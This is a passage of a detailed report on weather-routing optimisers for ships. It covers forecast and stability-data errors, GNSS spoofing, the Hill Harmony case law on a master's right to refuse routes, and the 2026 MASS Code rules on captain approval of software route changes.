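The forecast was good. It gave a swell of 4.8 metres and wind waves of 2.1 metres, and the officer of the watch logged about 5 metres of swell and wind waves of 1.2 to 2.4 metres. Whether the forecast sea broke a 6-metre limit depends on how the two heights are combined. MAIB adds them to get a combined maximum of 6.9 metres. Oceanographers usually combine significant wave heights by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5.2 metres. A captain and a program using the same 6-metre limit could therefore get different answers about whether a route meets it.

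The ship also had a system called Octopus, which combined forecasts and stability data with measurements of the ship's motion. It could raise an alarm if rolling or other motions exceeded chosen limits, but nobody had set those limits, so it gave no alarms on the voyage. Its motion record showed a 100% risk of parametric rolling on the evening before the accident and again at the time of the 20° rolls. The captain was watching a different display, based on the forecast, because the bridge team didn't fully understand what the system could do.

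On the evening before the accident, the captain altered course by just 6° and reduced the ship's rolling from 15° to below 10°. A program that searches a coarse grid may not be able to represent a change that small, so even on a good ocean track the crew still has to find a comfortable heading. Such adjustments don't always work. MAIB also describes *P&O Nedlloyd Genoa*, which lost 27 containers in 2006 after five large rolls, shortly after the captain had changed speed and course to reduce slamming and avoid parametric rolling.

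### Wrong data about the ship

*CMA CGM G. Washington* also had wrong figures in its loading computer, which calculates the ship's stability and the forces on its containers. One bay held 77 containers that were 53 feet long, built mainly for North American roads and railways and weaker than standard sea containers. The company that designed the securing arrangements had used the strength of a standard 45-foot container for them, and the loading computer used the same limits.

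The computer therefore showed every stack in that bay at less than 90% of its permitted load. After the accident, Bureau Veritas calculated that the 20° rolls had overloaded the corner posts of the 53-foot containers in 16 of the bay's 17 rows. The unusually large rolls explain part of the difference, but MAIB attributes the bay's collapse to the wrong assumptions about strength.

Bureau Veritas had approved the loading computer after checking that the computer's results for two loading conditions were within 5% of those from Bureau Veritas's own software. This tested the calculations, which can be correct even when someone has entered the wrong container strength. Approval of a routing program has the same weakness if the assessor checks the algorithm but not each ship's data.

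Wrong stability data can also make the program miscalculate which speeds are dangerous. Metacentric height, or GM, measures how strongly a ship resists a small heel, and the roll period is inversely proportional to its square root. If the program has a GM of 1.5 metres and a roll period of 22 seconds, it will calculate that the worst speed in 14-second head seas is about 11.5 knots. If the true GM is 1.8 metres, the roll period is 20.1 seconds and the worst speed is about 16.6 knots. The program might then raise the ship's speed to avoid rolling and cause it instead. IMO's circular suggests checking the roll period by timing the ship's rolls in a calm sea. If the measured period doesn't match the program's figure, the crew should correct the data before relying on the program's rolling limits.

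Draught errors matter most in shallow water. A ship that draws 14 metres in seawater draws about 35 centimetres more in fresh water, which is less dense. If a 48-metre-wide ship heels by 5°, one side goes about 2.1 metres deeper. An optimiser that takes the departure draught from a form and adds a small fixed clearance could send the ship over a shoal that it can't safely cross.

### Dangers between the points a program checks

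A route may meet a limit at every point the program checks and still break it between those points. At 16 knots, waypoints two hours apart are 32 nautical miles apart. A program that checks the depth only at the waypoints could plot a route that crosses a reef between them.

Forecasts also leave gaps between the times they cover. Suppose a storm moves at 25 knots, with waves 8 metres high at its centre and 4 metres high 75 nautical miles away. In the six hours between two forecast times, it travels 150 nautical miles. The midpoint of its path is 75 nautical miles from the centre at both times, so both forecasts give 4-metre waves there. Simple interpolation therefore also gives 4 metres at three hours, when the centre is passing over and the waves are 8 metres high. A better method tracks the storm's movement between the two forecasts or uses data at shorter intervals.

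*Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the general problem in a simplified ship-routing simulation. A ship crosses a square from one corner to the other, with an ecological reserve in the middle. Pollution must stay below a threshold everywhere in the square, and especially near the reserve. The researchers trained one program to respect this limit at the points of a 5 × 5 grid, then 10 × 10, then 50 × 50. The finer grids reduced the violations, but even with 2,500 points the program broke the limit between them.

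The solution first trains the program to keep the route within the limit at a short list of points. It then searches for a point where the new route breaks the limit by more than a small tolerance, adds that point to the list and trains again. It also drops points that no longer affect the route, so the list rarely exceeded 10 points. In the simulation, this removed the violations while keeping the route efficient.

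The method isn't a complete guarantee for a real ship. It searches for violations on a grid of up to 32 × 32 points, then refines the search in the most promising places. This works if the limit changes smoothly, as pollution does with distance, but the search is much more likely to miss an isolated rock. For depth, the program should check the whole strip of water the ship might use, including room on either side of the planned route.

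### False satellite positions

Even a perfect route is unsafe if the ship isn't where its equipment shows it to be. Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, so the receiver usually loses its position and raises an alarm. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, and the receiver may show a wrong position without warning.

On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah in the Red Sea. Schuler (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, reported that the maritime data company Windward considered spoofing the likely cause. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* says the tracking company Pole Star Global reached the same conclusion. The day before the grounding, according to gCaptain, several ships told UK Maritime Trade Operations, which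 collects security reports from merchant ships, about several hours of interference in the Red Sea.

The ship's AIS transmissions before the grounding included large jumps, and Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) notes that one position was about 80 kilometres inland. These jumps are good evidence of interference, but they don't fully explain the grounding, because an officer would notice if the chart showed the ship in the desert. A smaller, more believable error is more likely to have misled the crew, but no public account appears to show what their screens displayed.

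The ship was sailing again by July 2025. JCtrans' *MSC Container Ship Crosses Bab el-Mandeb for First Time in 18 Months* (2025), which relays a Lloyd's List report, says 46 containers were lost and 305 damaged in the grounding. Spoofing is the likely cause, but the ship's operator, MSC, doesn't appear to have confirmed it, and no official investigation report appears to be public as of late 2026. In October 2025, the EU's maritime security centre for the Indian Ocean, MSCIO (2025), still noted disruptions in the Red Sea, the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, and warned captains not to be reassured by a recent fall in reports.

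False positions are especially dangerous when equipment acts on them automatically. If the false position drifts to the left at half a knot, a track control system corrects by steering the ship to the right at the same rate. After two hours the ship is a mile off its track, but ECDIS still shows it on the line. A false position could also make HyperPilot, which automates speed, select the speed for another part of the voyage.

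Software can easily reject the biggest jumps in a ship's reported position. A ship making 16 knots travels about 500 metres in a minute, so a jump of several kilometres in that time must be an error. A false drift of half a knot shifts the reported position by only 15 metres a minute, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a current. To detect it, the crew or the software needs a source that doesn't use satellites, such as radar distances to a charted coast, compass bearings of landmarks or the depth under the keel. AIS doesn't help, because it normally broadcasts the position from the ship's own satellite receiver.

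### Why the cheapest route runs along the edge of the storm

If going round a storm uses extra fuel, an optimiser will go only as far round as its limits require. With a hard wave-height limit of 7 metres, the detour that uses the least fuel often passes through waves forecast at almost exactly 7 metres. If the forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, the ship has about an even chance of meeting waves above the limit.

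The real odds may be worse, because the program selects routes that look good in the forecast. Suppose two routes have true wave heights of 7.5 metres, and each forecast has an independent error, typically of 0.8 metres. The program picks the route with the lower forecast, which will on average be about 0.45 metres too low. Neighbouring routes usually share much of the same error, which weakens the effect, but comparing more routes strengthens it. Improving the program's search for cheap routes also makes it more likely to pick one where the forecast is mistakenly calm.

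*El Faro*'s captain reasoned in a similar way without an optimiser. On the morning of 30 September he expected to pass about 65 nautical miles south of the eye. The hurricane center's 24-hour forecast that morning was wrong by 62 miles, nearly the whole clearance. A month earlier he had avoided another storm by taking the longer, slower Old Bahama Channel route along the coast of Cuba. A program that minimised fuel or time would also have selected the direct route unless its limits ruled that route out.

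Unusually large individual waves add to the risk. MCA estimates that about one wave in 2,000 is twice the significant height. In waves with a 10-second period, a ship can expect such a wave about every five and a half hours. A ship on a route that stays just within a 7-metre limit on significant wave height for a day may therefore meet several waves of about 14 metres.

### Safeguards in the optimiser

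The simplest defence is to leave a margin between the planned route and the limit. If the typical error is 0.8 metres and errors follow a bell curve, planning for waves of at most 6 metres instead of 7 reduces the chance of exceeding 7 metres from 50% to about 11%. Marjanović measured errors of that size in waves of 2.5 to 4 metres, so the margin should probably be wider for larger waves. It should also shrink as the storm gets closer, because shorter forecasts are more accurate.

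Captains had a rule of this kind for tropical storms long before they had routing software. Under the 1-2-3 rule, a captain adds 100 nautical miles to the forecast radius of winds of 34 knots or more one day ahead, 200 miles two days ahead and 300 miles three days ahead, and keeps the ship outside the resulting area. The one-day and two-day margins were larger than the errors in Joaquin's forecast position, which were 62 and 180 miles. In 2016 the hurricane center replaced the rule on its danger charts with a method based on wind probabilities, which can give smaller margins when the forecast is more certain.

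Keeping a wide margin adds less distance if the ship changes course early. At 14 knots, a ship sails about 12 extra miles to move 200 miles to one side over five days, and about 55 extra miles to do it in one day. The routing company StormGeo told Fuhrmann that it now gives up to five days' notice of heavy weather. The forecast is less reliable that far ahead, so some early detours will turn out to be unnecessary, but they add little distance compared with late ones.

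Ensemble forecasts, which give a range of possible storms, let a program set the margin by probability. It could require a route to stay within the wave limit in at least 48 of 50 runs. However, runs of one model can share a mistake. For Joaquin, the European centre's model predicted the south-westward movement after its first two runs, while most other models didn't. A program that followed the majority would have been wrong, and nobody knew beforehand which model to trust. When the models disagree about a dangerous storm, the program should keep the ship clear of every plausible track, even one that looks unlikely, until the models agree.

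Hard limits should cover anything that could capsize the ship, ground it or break its cargo loose, because a fuel saving can't compensate for those. The numbers are harder to choose. *CMA CGM G. Washington* had at least four possible limits for roll angle. The loading computer used about 11.7°, which the captain considered impractical for a winter Pacific crossing. The company's limit was 15°, but he didn't know about it and relied on his own range of 15–20°. After the accident, Bureau Veritas calculated 16.5°. MAIB recommended that Bureau Veritas require loading software to calculate and display maximum roll and pitch angles for each loading condition and intended passage. A routing program could then use limits that match the cargo on board.

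Sometimes no route meets every hard limit, perhaps because a storm has grown across the whole track. The program should then report that it has no acceptable route and identify the limit responsible. If it relaxes a limit by itself to produce an answer, the captain may approve a route without knowing that it is unsafe.

ECDIS can independently check depth and charted dangers if the officer runs the check on the complete route with suitable safety settings. The officer must repeat the check for every revision. NAPA sent 20 route updates during the Lila Global voyage, and an update may add a leg across a shoal to a route that was previously clear. The check is less independent if ECDIS and the optimiser share an input. A wrong draught can produce both a bad route and a safety contour that fails to reveal the danger, and a false satellite position affects every system that uses it.

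ECDIS doesn't check the weather, so the route needs a separate weather check. A second program could test the proposed speeds and headings using another centre's forecast and a model of the ship's motion. It would look only for reasons to reject the route, not for ways to save fuel. If it found one, the ship could usually stay on the plan the captain had already approved while someone investigated. Near a growing storm, though, the old plan may be more dangerous than the new one, so the program should check both.

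## When may a captain refuse a route, and who can object?

A captain may refuse any route they judge unsafe, and no owner, charterer or routing company may lawfully stop them. If the captain refuses for another reason, people ashore can rarely stop the ship from taking the longer route, but the owner may have to pay for the lost time and fuel. Most reported disputes are about these costs.

### What the safety rules protect

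The main rule is SOLAS regulation V/34-1. As quoted on the website Ship Inspection, it bars the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" from preventing or restricting the master's decisions when the master, using professional judgement, considers them necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment.

The protection covers carrying out a decision as well as making it. Suppose a captain decides to slow down, but an automatic system keeps restoring the planned speed and only the office ashore can switch it off. The office would arguably be restricting the captain, even if everyone there agreed with the decision. Software isn't a "person", so whoever installed it or set its permissions would presumably be responsible.

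Because the test is professional judgement, the captain doesn't have to be right, but the decision has to be necessary for safety or the environment. A detour to spare the crew an uncomfortable night doesn't qualify, unless they are so tired that the ship is at risk. A detour to protect only the cargo probably doesn't either, although containers that break loose can injure people and pollute the sea. An earlier British rule, the UK Government's *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (1997), was narrower and protected only decisions necessary for the ship's safe navigation.

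Section 5.2 of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, IMO's mandatory code for companies that operate ships, requires a company's procedures to give the master (the captain) overriding authority, and the responsibility, to make decisions about safety and pollution and to ask the company for help. "Overriding" means that the captain's decision prevails over other people's. It doesn't guarantee a quick way to override a machine, so a captain could have full formal authority and still struggle to disengage the speed control.

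### IMO's advice on routing services

In 1983 IMO recommended, in resolution A.528(13), that governments tell their ships about available weather routing services, which it regarded as an aid to safety. It was more wary by 2002, when it issued *Participation of Ships in Weather Routeing Services* (MSC/Circ.1063). The circular followed a reopened British investigation into the loss of *Derbyshire*, a bulk carrier that sank off Okinawa in Typhoon Orchid in 1980. The ship had received routing advice, but the court concluded that the information wasn't good enough to help the master avoid the worst of the typhoon.

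In a circular on routing services, IMO observed that these services were still largely unregulated and that some served commercial convenience more than safety. It warned that commercial considerations could put "undue pressure" on masters to accept excessive risks. It also noted that some owners and charterers might trust advice from a distant office more than the forecasts and warnings available to the master on the spot. IMO reads SOLAS as protecting the master's right to depart from advice that conflicts with their professional judgement. The circular is guidance and deals with advice from a routing service, so it doesn't settle what happens when a charterer orders the master to follow that advice.

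The circular also sets minimum standards for the services. Where possible, a provider should tell the master where its data came from, how accurate they are and how likely the weather pattern is to change. The advice should suit the ship's speed and handling, and should come more often when conditions are changing quickly. The master should have to reply to each piece of advice with at least the ship's position, course and speed. IMO also wants masters to report the weather they see and propose the route they prefer.

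The Dutch government's online collection of shipping rules still lists IMO's circular as valid, but the circular's standard that every piece of advice should get a reply assumes that a person acts on the advice. Software that "acts after approval" can easily meet that standard. But if a revised speed plan goes straight to the engine control, the ship may have changed speed before the captain replies.

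### *The Hill Harmony*

The leading English case on routing orders is *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*, which the House of Lords, then the highest English appeal court, decided in December 2000. It arose from two voyages from Vancouver to Japan in the first half of 1994.

On two voyages, the charterers of the bulk carrier *Hill Harmony* ordered it to follow the great circle, the shorter northern route, on the advice of the routing service Ocean Routes. Both times the captain instead took a rhumb line, a more southerly track with a constant compass course. According to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, a commentary on the High Court judgment, this added about 7.7 days and 1,200 miles to one voyage, and four days and 900 miles to the other. At 13 knots, 1,200 miles takes less than four days, so on the voyage that took 7.7 days longer, the ship must also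 have sailed more slowly than the charterers had expected on the northern route.

*Navigation or Employment?*, a later commentary, puts the charterers' claim for time and fuel at almost $90,000. The charterers relied on two duties in clause 8 of the New York Produce Exchange form, a widely used time charter. The captain had to make each voyage with the "utmost despatch" (without avoidable delay) and obey the charterers' orders about the ship's employment. The owners replied that choosing a route was navigation, which remained their responsibility. The contract also incorporated international rules that excuse an owner for the captain's errors in navigation. No clause required the ship to follow Ocean Routes' advice, as the shipowners' insurer Steamship Mutual points out in *Time Charter* (2000).

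The captain explained that he had met heavy weather on the northern route the previous October. The arbitrators heard no witnesses and had only a sketchy statement from him. The majority decided that one bad voyage several months earlier didn't justify refusing the order. They also had evidence that 360 ships had used the northern route over three months.

The case then went through three courts, and the result changed twice:

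| Stage | View of the captain's choice of ocean route | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, by a majority | A matter of employment, and the captain had no good reason to disobey | Charterers |
| High Court | A matter of navigation | Owners |
| Court of Appeal, 1999 | A matter of navigation, because he acted in good faith for the ship's safety | Owners |
| House of Lords, 2000 | A matter of employment, unless safety or another good reason requires a different route | Charterers |

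The High Court judge reasoned that charterers could choose the ship's destination but not its route. He classed an order to go to a particular port as employment, and an order to pass on a particular side of an island as navigation. He treated the choice of an entire ocean route as navigation too. The UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, written for the shipowners it insures, explains that on this view the captain could take any route, justified or not. Charterers were alarmed, and *Rights to Routes*, a commentary on the Court of Appeal's decision, warned that without a special clause they would be "at the mercy of masters" who ignored their instructions.

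In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham held that charterers may direct the route as well as the destination, subject to safety and the terms of the charter. Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001) reproduces the main passages from Lord Hobhouse, who treated the choice of ocean route as part of scheduling the ship and making money from it. He thought neither a preference for calm water nor a wish to avoid heavy weather was a good reason to go south, because ships are built to sail safely in heavy weather.

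Lord Hobhouse added that the charterers would have won even without the order, because the duty of utmost despatch required the captain to take the shortest route. Even if a charterer only recommends a route, the captain therefore needs a reason for taking a much longer one. The UK P&I Club notes that a New York tribunal had reached a similar result in *Reefer Express Lines v Cool Carriers*, on facts less favourable to the charterers.

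The defence for errors in navigation failed because the captain had chosen not to do what the contract required, rather than making a mistake of seamanship. An English court relied on this distinction in 2023 in the *Afra Oak* case, which the CML CMI Database of maritime judgments summarises. The master had anchored in Indonesian waters, contrary to the charterer's orders, and the navy detained the ship. The tribunal found that he had made a genuine navigational mistake, so the owner could use the defence.

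### The safety exception

The Lords left the captain's authority over safety intact. Lord Hobhouse said a captain may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owners haven't agreed to bear, and in extreme situations must refuse it. The captain can also change course at sea to avoid danger, or leave a port that has become unsafe.

In the contract dispute, however, the captain's own view of the danger didn't settle the matter. This is compatible with SOLAS's reliance on the master's professional judgement, because SOLAS prevents the charterer from forcing the ship onto the northern route, while the contract determines who pays if the ship takes the southern one. A later claim for money probably doesn't "restrict" the captain in the SOLAS sense, since the ship did sail the route he chose. But it may well influence the next captain, who knows that the owner lost $90,000.

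The reason also has to exist when the captain makes the decision. In the arbitration over an unauthorised crew change, the owners relied on *The Hill Harmony* and lost. Lester Aldridge's *Arbitration ruling rejects retrospective weather report in charterparty dispute* explains that the charterers' routing company had recommended a northerly course to avoid a developing storm off Japan. The captain went through the Kanmon Strait instead, adding about 320 miles, 1.2 days and 21 tons of fuel. About six months later, the owners obtained a report from another routing agency supporting the strait route. The arbitrator rejected it, partly because the captain couldn't have relied on it when choosing the route.

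The captain in *The Hill Harmony* refused a route because he had met bad weather there in October, on another voyage. A captain can give a much better reason by identifying a specific danger to the ship on the planned route, such as "The forecast gives 14-second head seas tomorrow, our roll period is 22 seconds and the plan calls for 12 knots." An arbitrator could check this reason against the formula in IMO's guidance on rolling. It would also justify refusing a route on which every wave is below the optimiser's height limit.

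The decision is harder when routing services disagree. Cyprus Shipping News' *Safety Trumps Savings* (2022) describes a 33,000-deadweight-ton bulk carrier whose captain received two different routes one December. The charterer's service recommended the great circle through the Bering Sea, but warned of force 7 winds and 5-metre waves near Unimak Passage in the Aleutian Islands. A rival service, which is the source of this account, recommended another route but accepted that the charterer's would have brought a saving. After *The Hill Harmony*, 5-metre waves alone probably wouldn't justify refusing the charterer's route. The captain would need to explain why the waves were dangerous for this ship, perhaps because of its cargo or the expected rolling. The rival's advice would at least be evidence from the time of the decision, although the charterer could object that the owner was paying for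 it.

### When the order comes from software

The captain of *Hill Harmony* made one routing decision per voyage, before sailing. Modern software may propose a new route every time a forecast comes out. At four proposals a day, a captain on a 14-day crossing would get 56, and spending ten minutes on each would take more than nine hours.

The contract determines whether each of these is an order. A charterer can adopt a program's route as its own order, as the charterers did with Ocean Routes' advice in 1994. But many charters treat routing as advice. ShipOpsInsights (2025), a blog on ship operations, quotes a clause in which the shipping company Oldendorff offers advice from services such as StormGeo and leaves the final decision on safe navigation to the captain. Under a clause like this, a new route file isn't an order unless the charterer tells the ship to follow it. The captain still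 has a duty of utmost despatch, so he or she can't simply ignore the file.

Frequent updates also make employment harder to distinguish from navigation. Choosing between a northern and a southern Pacific route is employment, while choosing which side of a fishing fleet to pass on is navigation. A program might move the track five miles for the commercial aim of saving half a ton of fuel, but officers make many changes that small for safety. The purpose of the change seems a better test than its size, because Lord Hobhouse based his reasoning on the ship's schedule and earnings. Under that test, the charterer could order the five-mile change, but the captain could refuse it if it took the ship too close to a shoal.

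The law on speed is less clear. The Lords dealt with a captain who took too long, whereas an optimiser often slows the ship to save fuel. Slowing down isn't utmost despatch in the ordinary sense, so an owner should want a clause that permits it. Without one, a captain who follows the charterer's speed plan might face a complaint about delay from someone else with an interest in the cargo.

A good reason for refusing a route may also stop applying during the voyage. Suppose a captain turns south on Monday to avoid a storm, adding 200 miles to the trip. On Wednesday the storm weakens, and the program calculates that turning back north would save 80 miles. If the captain stays south, the charterer could accept Monday's decision and still claim for the 80 miles. Such a claim would have been hard to calculate in 1994, but a program that stores every forecast and proposed route can do it in minutes.

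Owners and charterers could limit these arguments by agreeing when the captain has to reconsider. A charter could set a minimum saving, such as 5 tons of fuel, much as Marjanović's routing method does. The captain could also give one reason for refusing many proposals, such as that the ship will stay out of seas above 5 metres until the crew have repaired a cargo lashing.

Charterers will have more evidence too, but some of it may be weaker than it looks. In *The Hill Harmony*, the 360 ships that took the northern route were good evidence that the route was usual, because their captains had presumably made separate decisions. If 360 ships now follow the same route because they use the same forecast and similar software, their routes could all contain the same mistake.

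On a ship where the software changes speed by itself, the captain refuses by overriding it. The system's log will probably record the time to the second, but it won't show that there was fog unless an officer enters it. Overriding the system because of fog is a safety decision, but if the officer then forgets to re-engage it for six hours after the fog clears, the owner has no defence under SOLAS to a claim for the extra fuel used in those hours.

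### Performance claims

A captain can also come under pressure without receiving an order. The speed and fuel consumption promised in a time charter usually apply only in good weather, often defined as wind up to force 4 and waves up to 1.25 metres (state 3 on the Douglas scale). After the voyage, the charterer's routing company calculates how fast the ship went in those conditions. If the owner promised 13 knots and the company calculates 12.6, a 4,000-mile voyage took almost ten hours too long. At $15,000 a day, the charterer deducts about $6,100.

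The result depends heavily on which periods count as good weather. EGA Legal's *London Arbitration 15/23* summarises a dispute in which the routing company equated sea state 3 with 2-metre waves, which would count some rough days as good ones and make the ship look slow. The company also failed to allow for routine changes of course. The arbitrators rejected its analysis but still let the charterers deduct a smaller amount because fouling on the hull and propeller had slowed the ship.

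Ignoring course changes when calculating a ship's speed matters for safety. If a ship sails 312 miles in a day at 13 knots, but six of those miles come from a detour around a fishing fleet, it advances only 306 miles along the planned track. An analyst who measures only that progress will calculate a speed of 12.75 knots. An officer who knows this may hesitate to give the fishing boats plenty of room.

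The ship's own records offer some protection because, according to the shipowners' insurer West P&I, London arbitrators have long preferred the weather in the ship's logs to the weather reported by the charterer's routing company. This gives crews a good reason to keep careful logs, but also a reason to record slightly worse weather than they met, which is partly why charterers want independent data.

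Charterers sometimes contest small amounts. *Tivat Shipping & Investment BV v Associated Transport Line Inc*, reported in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, concerns five voyages the *Trinity Square* made from Florida to Trinidad in 1997. The captain took a longer route each time because it was hurricane season, and the charterers deducted $22,702, or about $4,500 per voyage.

### Questions from ashore

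ShipOpsInsights explains that under the Oldendorff clause, a captain should tell the charterer and the routing company about any departure from the route and keep them informed of the ship's speed, fuel consumption and remaining fuel. This is reasonable, but it also allows several people ashore to question a detour within minutes.

Fuel costs and emissions rules give them more reason to ask. A detour that burns 30 tons of fuel costs $18,000 at $600 a ton and emits about 93 tons of carbon dioxide. Fuhrmann reports that efficiency figures now influence which ships win contracts, so a cautious voyage may affect the owner's next charter as well as the current one.

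The marine insurer Gard says that crews now adjust their plans more often to optimise voyages, and that increasingly complex commercial considerations influence decisions on board. SOLAS and the usual charter clauses protect the captain's discretion, but Gard considers support from the captain's own company important too, particularly when a charterer stands to gain from the recommended route. It also suggests that people may rely more on routing services because the services are sophisticated.

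The support Gard describes is probably more important than another legal protection. The employer decides on a captain's promotion and next contract, and a captain who is passed over can't easily prove that a refusal three months earlier was the reason. Captains will report more dangers to an office that responds to a refusal by asking what they need than to one that first asks what the detour cost.

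### How often captains face pressure or say no

No published survey or interview study appears to measure how often captains decline routing advice or how often people ashore pressure them to accept it, so the available evidence is indirect.

CHIRP Maritime, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports from seafarers, has published a case in which a captain came under pressure over the cost of an escort tug. CHIRP found that the chartering team had little connection with safety and that the ship's managers didn't support the captain's openness with the port authorities. The dispute was about a tug rather than a route, but a captain who wanted an expensive detour would often deal with the same two departments. Confidential reports can show that such pressure exists but not how common it is, because people have little reason to report a voyage on which the office agreed with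 the captain.

Arbitrations, by contrast, involve only captains who refused a route, and only when somebody thought the money was worth pursuing. Neither source includes captains who gave in and had an uneventful crossing.

Compliance figures cover ordinary voyages but don't include crews' reasons for their choices. The crew on NAPA's Lila Global voyage may have declined up to a fifth of the proposals, or missed some of them. DeepSea's figure of about 40% for speed changes made by hand doesn't include reasons either.

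Routing companies could answer much of the question from their own records, which include the proposals, the ships' replies and the weather that followed. Researchers could take 500 refusals and ask experienced captains to judge each one using only the information available at the time. Cases in which a captain wanted to refuse but didn't would be harder to find, and researchers would probably have to interview captains in confidence.

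### The charterers' reply

Charterers can fairly reply that captains sometimes refuse routes out of habit. *Hill Harmony* is their best example, since the arbitrators could only guess why the captain went south on the second voyage. At 13 knots, the extra 900 miles would take nearly three days. A ship burning 25 tons of fuel a day would use about 72 more tons, costing roughly $43,000 at $600 a ton, and the charterer would also owe hire for the extra days.

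The law supports charterers who object when a captain avoids ordinary rough weather. *Subject to the master's responsibility for safety*, a passage from a textbook on time charters, explains that ships should be designed and maintained to sail through normal heavy weather. An owner who neglects the hatch covers therefore can't expect the charterer to pay for routes that keep them dry. The captain should still refuse a route that the ship can't safely sail in its present condition, but the owner should bear the cost.

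But a captain's experience can be more than habit. A captain who has seen the same ship roll badly in a long swell knows something that the performance model may not include. The *Hill Harmony* captain's earlier voyage could have been useful evidence if he had connected it to the forecast or to the ship's condition in 1994. Charterers are entitled to ask a captain to make that connection. They have a much weaker case for treating every departure from an optimised route as waste, because the route's quality depends on the limits and data used to calculate it.

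The charterer and the owner also value caution differently. Suppose a detour costs $30,000 and an accident would cost $30 million. The detour is worth taking if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than one in 1,000. But under a time charter the charterer pays for most of the detour, while much of the loss from an accident would fall on the owner and the crew. The charterer will therefore tend to want too few detours, and the owner, who pays little for the extra safety, may accept too many. They could settle part of this disagreement before the voyage by agreeing on limits for waves and rolling that suit the ship and its cargo. The captain could then cite those limits when refusing a route that exceeded them, and would have to explain only other refusals.

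## What do the 2026 rules on autonomous ships require?

Under the MASS Code, software that navigates a ship must get the captain's approval before it follows or changes a voyage plan. The Code also calls for a quick way to take back control, one responsible captain at any time, and a record of the software's decisions. But it is voluntary, and it probably doesn't cover most of the crewed ships on which software already changes the speed.

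IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. Part I of the Code contains the scope and definitions. Part II sets principles for every ship certified under the Code, such as human oversight and record-keeping. Part III covers particular functions, including navigation, and the flag State (the country that registers the ship) can waive chapters that don't fit the ship. Nearly every provision uses the word "should", but a ship has to meet the relevant ones to get a certificate.

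To apply for that certificate, the owner or builder describes how people and software will share the work, assesses the risks and tests the systems. A software update that may affect compatibility, security or stability can require another survey. This could be a problem for routing companies, which can update their software far more often than surveyors visit ships.

### The captain approves the plan and every change to it

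Under paragraph 16.4.1.1, an autonomous navigation system that receives a voyage plan should not be able to use or modify it without "an approval, including verification of its correctness, by the master". IMO is asking for a technical lock, so a company instruction telling officers to consult the captain wouldn't be enough. The requirement covers modifications of any size, and the captain has to check each one rather than just press "accept".

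This settles who approves later changes, which IMO's 1999 guidelines on voyage planning left open.

The wording is weaker for a system that draws up the plan itself, as HiNAS Control does on *HMM Emerald*. Paragraph 16.4.1.2 requires such a system to present its plan in a form the captain can approve, but it doesn't repeat the ban on unapproved changes. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a system allowed to write a plan may also revise it without approval. That argument is weak, because it would give software more freedom as it took over more of the captain's work, but IMO could rule it out by repeating the one-sentence ban in the mandatory version.

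It is also unclear whether the captain can authorise the officer of the watch to approve a change. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), the committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the captain's tasks. Until IMO or a flag State clarifies this, the cautious reading is that the captain approves each change personally.

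### When the ship has to leave its track

Because no ship follows its planned route exactly, paragraph 16.4.4 lets the system carry out the route within "predefined limits of allowable deviation". The system must alert the captain if conditions require a departure from the voyage plan. IMO gives no figure for these limits and doesn't state who sets them or whether they cover speed. They are most naturally read as part of the plan the captain approves. They should also cover speed, since safe speeds are part of the plan under the 1999 guidelines.

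An alert isn't a request for permission, and IMO doesn't explain what the system should do while it waits for an answer. The approval rule suggests that it should stay within the existing limits. To avoid a collision, the system may act without prior approval, but it must follow the collision regulations, act in good time and avoid creating another intolerable risk.

The system also has to react when the ship can no longer stay within its operational envelope, the stated conditions and limits for autonomous or remote operation. These can include wind, sea state, visibility and traffic. IMO's example of a traffic limit is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles, similar to the practice on *HMM Emerald*, where the software is allowed to handle only two or three ships. Outside the envelope, the ship notifies the crew and enters a fallback state that its designers have defined and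 assessed in advance. It might, for example, slow down and keep its bow towards the waves.

A fault in one system doesn't necessarily trigger this. If a camera fails but the ship can still operate safely within its envelope, the IMO calls the condition a degraded state.

### A change of plan at 03:00

Suppose a container ship certified under the Code is crossing the North Pacific at 13 knots. The captain has approved a plan that lets the ship deviate up to two miles either side of the track and vary its speed between 11 and 14 knots. At 03:00 a new forecast arrives, and the software proposes moving the track 40 miles south and slowing by one knot.

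| Change | Within the approved limits? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Move the track 40 miles | No | The captain checks and approves it first |
| Slow from 13 to 12 knots | Yes | The software can do it, and the officer can override it |
| Slow from 13 to 10 knots | No | The captain checks and approves it first |
| Turn to avoid a fishing boat | Collision rules apply | The software can act at once |

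If the plan gave a single speed of 13 knots with no range, slowing down by one knot would need approval too.

Waiting for the captain usually adds little distance. If the storm is two days ahead, changing course immediately to be 40 miles further south by then adds about 1.3 miles. Changing course four hours later, after the captain has slept, adds about 1.4 miles. If the storm is only 12 hours away, the same delay raises the extra distance from about 5 miles to 7.4, so the officer should wake the captain.

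The speed change needs no approval, but it may be the more dangerous of the two changes. If the ship has a roll period of 22 seconds and meets 14-second head seas, parametric rolling is worst at about 11.5 knots. Slowing from 13 knots to 12 brings the ship closer to that speed, which is also within the approved range.

IMO partly addresses this in the Code's chapter on stability. The ship should have a system that measures its motions, raises an alert when they pass set thresholds, and can suggest a different speed or course to suit the waves. The requirement for thresholds would have helped on *CMA CGM G. Washington*, where nobody had set the motion limits. But the system only has to be able to suggest a change, so a person or another program must still make it.

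### Can the captain approve wide limits in advance?

A captain who doesn't want to be woken at night might approve a limit of 50 miles on each side of the track before sailing. A 40-mile shift would then fall within the limits. Because the IMO sets no maximum width, an owner could argue that the software was carrying out the approved plan, not changing it.

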